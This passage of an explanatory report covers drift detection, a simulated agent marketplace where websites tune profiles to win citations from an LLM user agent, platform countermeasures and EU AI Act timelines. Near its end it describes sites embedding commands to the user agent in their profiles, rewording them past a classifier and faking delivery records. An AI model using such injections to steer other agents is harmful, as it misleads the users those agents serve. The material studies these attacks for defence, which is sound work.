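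If two of 99 past harmless connections were at least as unusual as the new one, p is 0.03. The system rejects predictions whose scores are too unusual for their class, and it retrains the detector when rejections suggest that the traffic has changed. It can calculate p without a label for the new connection, but it needs labels to retrain the detector.

The researchers recorded traffic from ten household devices during simulated attacks. They trained the detector either on their own earlier recordings or on one of two public datasets, and the best versions were highly accurate in all three settings. Running time depended heavily on how often the system checked for drift. With one public dataset, checking after every connection led to 3,133 recalibrations and took 57 hours. Checking in batches whose size adapted to the traffic reduced this to seven recalibrations and 30 minutes, with slightly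 better results.

One version of the evaluator never triggered retraining in two of the three settings. This did no harm because the detector's F1 stayed above 0.99 there, but the researchers could confirm that only because they had labels. Most of the attacks were floods of traffic, which are easier to recognise than someone quietly copying files, and because the attacks were recorded, the attackers could not respond to the detector. If a detector confidently mistook type B attacks for typical harmless traffic, those attacks would get high p-values and raise no alarm.

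### What a reviewer may conclude

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A conformal threshold from data collected before release | The stated error rate, on average, for cases exchangeable with the past ones | The error rate once people respond to the threshold |
| A reweighted threshold | The stated error rate, if the team knows the new inputs and the labels follow the same rule as before | Whether estimated weights are correct, especially if they are nearly all equal |
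| Performative risk control | An error rate within the limit at every step, with the stated probability, if τ is large enough | Whether responses are stronger or slower than assumed |
| A threshold that hardly changes on recalibration | Approximate coverage of the traffic in the latest round | Whether the threshold will move again, and how many errors occurred along the way |
| A series of small steps, each compared with the one before | No single step was large | How large the total change is |
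| A drift alarm | The scores or embeddings probably changed | Whether accuracy fell, and whether people were responding to the system |
| No drift alarm | The detector found no large change in what it measures | Whether rare or successful attacks are getting through |
| Two models that give opposite verdicts | At least one of them is wrong about this message | Which one is wrong |
| Two models that agree | They reached the same verdict | Whether both made the same mistake |
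| A low conformal p-value | The case is unusual for its predicted class | Whether it is an attack |
| A random audit of allowed traffic | An estimate of current misses, with a margin of error | The number of misses after the next change |

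## Changing platform rules to keep the data informative

Audits, updates and alarms deal with people's responses after they happen. A platform can also change its rules to make harmful responses unprofitable. Suppose a seller falsely claims that a lamp is waterproof and makes 20 extra sales at a profit of $5 each, earning $100 from the lie. If the platform makes sellers pay for returns, and 12 of the 20 buyers send the lamp back at a cost to the seller of $10 each, the seller earns $40 on the other 8 lamps but pays $120 for returns, losing $80 overall. Sellers whose lamps are waterproof still gain from the claim, so the word "waterproof" becomes useful evidence again. Unlike retraining, which only picks a new model θ, a new rule changes the distribution map D(θ).

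### A market that settled at a harmful point

*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule of this kind in a simulated market called WildRegistry. Each of the market's 100 websites has a profile of up to 75 words and a content agent, which is an LLM that searches the site's documents. For each request, a user agent reads the profiles, chooses a few sites and cites some of the documents they return. It must choose before it sees any documents, so it can't first check whether the profiles are accurate. The researchers collected 9,771 real search requests and replayed them in their original order. Their main results cover 4,675 of these requests, spread over 60 active days.

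Ten sites could revise their profiles after each day, based only on which requests they had received and which of their documents the user agent had cited. The other 90 sites kept the same profiles, and no site could change its documents. In one revision, Academia.edu, a network for researchers, added a line recommending itself for requests about research and sustainability.

The ten sites' exposure is their share of all citations, with earlier citations weighted more heavily. It rose by 48.6%, from 5.11% to 7.60%. Selection quality, which compares the user agent's top five sites with the best possible choice on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 51.91 to 50.66.

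Exposure and quality can move apart because a site gains from a citation however little it helps the user. If a share α of an answer's citations moves from a document of relevance r⁻ to one of relevance r⁺, the answer's relevance changes by

α(r⁺ − r⁻)

When relevance is graded from 0 to 3, moving 20% of the citations from a document graded 3 to one graded 1 lowers the average relevance of the user's citations by 0.4, but the site that gained the citations records only a success.

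The profiles then nearly stopped changing. The ten sites changed their claims on 38.9% of site-days during the first 20 days and on 2.5% during the last 20. This is roughly a stable point in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, and it is harmful. Selective labels help keep it in place because each site has records only for the requests it won and never learns which better site it displaced.

### Paying for delivery

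Guo and colleagues' remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit (DEC), uses the platform's record of which sites' documents ended up in answers. It has two parts:

- Credit looks for an earlier, similar request on which the user agent cited a site's document. If the document's title also fits the new request, the platform attaches a note about that citation to the site's profile.
- Withhold removes a site from the current selection if the site has changed its original profile, the user agent has chosen it at least twice for similar requests, and none of those requests led to a citation. The platform may fill one freed place with the next candidate that has a past citation.

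Academia.edu's new profile had won it one of the five places for a request about the history of golf tourism in Spain. Withhold removed the site because earlier selections for similar requests had produced no citations. The Guardian took the place, with a note that an answer about Spanish golf courses had used one of its articles.

With both rules, selection quality rose to 52.80, above its level when no site adapted. Credit alone raised quality by 1.40 points and Withhold alone by 0.21, but together they raised it by 2.14. Withhold frees a place, and Credit provides evidence about which site should fill it. The ten sites kept 89.7% of the exposure they had gained by adapting.

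The researchers combine quality S and exposure V into a single welfare gain:

G = (S − S_adapt) + λ(V − V_adapt)

S_adapt and V_adapt are the values when sites adapt without the rules. The weight λ is the quality that users lost per unit of exposure the sites gained, 1.25/2.49, or about 0.50. The result is 2.14 − 0.50 × 0.26 = 2.01 points. The formula counts only the ten adapting sites as providers. Citation shares in each answer add up to 100%, so the other 90 sites lost whatever those ten gained. The gain in selection quality is therefore better evidence for DEC than the welfare figure.

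#### Whether the profiles became more truthful

A claim counts as unbacked if the user agent never cited the site on an earlier request that matched the claim. By the end, the share of unbacked claims was 43.8% lower with DEC than without it. The sites still sought exposure, but their records now contained more successes on topics they could deliver on, and the profile had little room for anything else.

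A further test, which excluded the direct effect of the two rules, showed that they had made the profiles themselves more informative. The researchers switched both rules off and gave the same user agent only the profiles that sites had written under each regime. Selection quality was 2.47 points higher with the profiles written under DEC, and 2.27 points higher on 404 requests for which DEC had found no similar earlier request.

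The paper's formal explanation is less convincing than this test. The paper scores a topic by its cited selections minus γ times its uncited ones, and proves that the gap between a delivered topic and a withheld one keeps growing. But Withhold stops the withheld topic from collecting more uncited selections, which would lower its score further, so by this formula the gap could grow even faster without Withhold.

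#### Simpler rules in the same market

The researchers also ran a shorter comparison over 30 days and 1,465 requests.

| Platform rule | Selection quality | Exposure of the ten adapting sites |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no site adapts | 52.61 | 4.17% |
| None | 51.01 | 5.19% |
| Delete stock promotional phrases | 50.40 | 6.27% |
| Reject suspicious profiles | 50.43 | 5.92% |
| Reward verifiable content | 51.22 | 3.95% |
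| Rank sites by their overall citation record | 41.95 | 2.48% |
| Rank sites by their record on similar requests | 49.17 | 7.14% |
| Show the agent records of similar requests | 52.23 | 4.25% |
| DEC | 53.27 | 5.99% |

The marketplace's scam filter could fail the same way the phrase rule did. Seven of the 90 unchanging sites used the listed phrases, but none of the ten adapting sites did. The rule therefore weakened only sites that weren't trying to influence the agent, and the adapting sites gained exposure.

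An overall reputation score did worst. It estimates a site's chance of being cited as (citations + 1)/(selections + 2), so a site cited in eight of ten selections scores 0.75 regardless of what the requests were about. But a good record on word definitions is weak evidence that a site can explain a protest in Cuba. DEC instead links each piece of evidence to the request that produced it.

### Where Delivery-Evidence Credit could fail

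The main results use one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, for every agent. In two full repeats with DeepSeek, DEC raised selection quality by 1.38 and 2.00 points. In 30-day tests with Gemini and Qwen models, it raised quality by 1.49 and 2.00 points. But adaptation hadn't lowered quality with Qwen in the first place, and the quality of the cited documents barely changed with Gemini. Without the limit of eight claims per update, adaptation lowered quality by 2.23 points, and DEC recovered only 1.53 of them.

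An LLM, GPT-4o, also judged which documents were relevant. A human graded 96 of the same request-document pairs and gave the same grade as GPT-4o to 58% of them. Nearly all the disagreements were by one grade, and agreement was higher on whether a document answered the request at all. These errors add noise, but they would favour DEC only if GPT-4o tended to overrate the sites that DEC promotes.

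The term "delivery evidence" overstates what a citation shows, which is only that the user agent used a document. The agent may cite a false document or ignore a good one. Of the sites that Withhold removed, 12.7% had relevant documents for the request. Better selection also raised the average correctness score of the written answers, as judged by another LLM, only from 4.554 to 4.571.

WildRegistry has a fixed list of sites, so it can't show what happens to newcomers. A new site has no citations, so it gets no note from Credit and can't fill a freed place. Withhold doesn't affect it as long as it keeps its original profile. A platform could give new sites some trial selections on requests that fit their profiles. If a site has a 30% chance of a citation each time, five independent trials give it an 83% chance of at least one.

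A dishonest site could also exploit that original profile by registering with inflated claims and never editing them, since Withhold applies only to sites that have changed their profiles. Credit needs just one earlier citation, which a site might get by posing as a user and sending a request that only its own documents answer. The site could also write document titles that fit many requests, since Credit checks only titles. The paper includes no test of sites that fake their delivery records.

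Its closest test let the ten sites rewrite documents as well as profiles. Selection quality was then 51.97 with DEC and 50.94 without it, so DEC no longer brought quality up to the 52.61 measured when no site adapted. In another test, sites put commands to the user agent in their profiles. Without any defence, this more than doubled their exposure compared with ordinary rewriting. A separate classifier blocked the commands at registration, but sites that learn what it blocks could reword them. A platform that adopts DEC would therefore still need a safety system and audits of whether cited documents helped.

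### Other rules and how people could game them

A platform can check sellers' claims directly when it can test the goods. A marketplace for tools could run each tool and show the results beside the vendor's description, which would have exposed the inflated claims in Toolflation. A vendor who knew the test cases could make a tool that works only on those, so the platform should choose them at random and keep them secret. Vendors might also neglect whatever the platform doesn't test.

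Agent identification links an account to an owner who is responsible for it. The link could be a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement that others can check. For example, a company could sign a statement confirming that it operates an agent. The marketplace could then separate human reports from agent traffic and group accounts that share an owner. However, a scammer could still buy or steal a verified identity, and a credential would not show whether the agent or its owner came up with a particular post.

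Rate limits make it harder to act at scale, but they provide no information by themselves. Moltbook's limits appeared to reduce new agents' activity immediately. Suppose a marketplace allows each new account three listings a day. A scammer who wants to post 300 a day must open 100 accounts, which costs nothing if accounts are free and $500 if each needs a $5 identity check. The limit also removes evidence, because 100 accounts with three listings each look like ordinary newcomers, while one account with 300 would stand out. A platform should therefore introduce identification before the limit or together with it.

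Provenance marks record that an AI system produced a text or image. They can help a team keep synthetic examples out of a training set, where they might crowd out rare attacks. A scammer can avoid the marks by using a model that doesn't add them, so a missing mark is poor evidence that a person made the content. If honest sellers keep their marks and scammers don't, a filter that treats marked text as suspicious will mostly block honest sellers. Marks also don't show whether a claim is true.

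#### Separating agents' markets from people's

A more drastic rule would keep agents' transactions apart from the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe agent markets by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by their permeability, meaning how easily events inside them affect the outside economy. They expect a highly permeable market to emerge by default. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden fall in share prices.

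They suggest that a separate currency for agents, with human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money, could provide partial insulation. The exchange point would be a useful place for a safety team to collect data, because scam proceeds must pass through it before anyone can spend them as ordinary money. But agents inside the market would still respond to one another, so the feedback loop would continue. Training a filter on data from that market would also do little to help it detect scams aimed at people.

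Complete separation would make the market useless, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, because agents need to book real hotel rooms and buy real goods. Partial separation requires many companies to act together, because if one marketplace kept agents out while its rivals let them in, agents and their customers could go to the rivals. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, so it is unknown how much insulation a separate currency would provide.

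### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops covers only systems it classes as high-risk, such as the hiring tool in aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. Many of the safety systems discussed here fall outside this class. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it does not list marketplace scam filters separately.

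In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) connect this Article 15 rule to performative prediction and selection bias. They argue that a feedback loop around a fixed model may still fall under the article's first paragraph, which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. According to the text on the European Commission's page, developers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If the phrase filter were a high-risk system, its declared accuracy of 80% would have been wrong within a month.

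Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". The European Commission's *Recital 155* extends this to interaction with other devices and software, and describes monitoring as key for systems that keep learning.

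Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 15 unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
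|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems released before August 2026 must meet the Act's duty to mark synthetic content |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws the Act lists |

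The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, but that article requires developers to check their systems against the postponed rules, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so a developer who updates a model every week can't tell from it whether the exemption still applies.

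Under strict conditions, the amendment lets teams process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This applies to teams outside the high-risk class too. A marketplace could use the permission to check whether its filter is driving away one group of honest sellers, though the amendment doesn't require such checks.

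### Who can see a loop that crosses companies

Suppose an AI company updates the model behind many buyer agents. Sales on a marketplace shift, sellers' agents rewrite their listings, and a third company's guardrail starts blocking more text. The AI company knows when it changed the model, but not why a seller reworded a listing. The marketplace has the listings and sales data, but not the agents' private instructions. The guardrail company has only the text its customers send. Tomašev and colleagues point out that there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system.

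DEC avoids this problem in the simulation because one platform holds every delivery record. If five companies ran competing user agents, each would hold only its own records. A site that had failed twice with each of two companies would look untested to the other three. Pooling the records would help, but the notes that Credit attaches contain earlier users' requests, and a request can identify a person even if it doesn't include their name.

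In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the widest view. Under the amendment, it supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to explain their systems, give access to them and keep data. These orders could cover both the AI company and a very large marketplace in the example. But the AI Office has these powers only to enforce the AI Act, so a harmful loop in which every company obeys the law could continue without an investigation.

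Companies could exchange dated records of their changes, such as new models, ranking rules and instruction files, without sharing customer data. A marketplace could then compare the date its sales shifted with the date an AI company updated its model, which could help it avoid mistaking honest sellers for fraudsters. Dates alone can't prove a cause, especially when several companies make changes in the same week. The causes would be easier to separate if companies staggered their changes or first released each one to a random part of the market.
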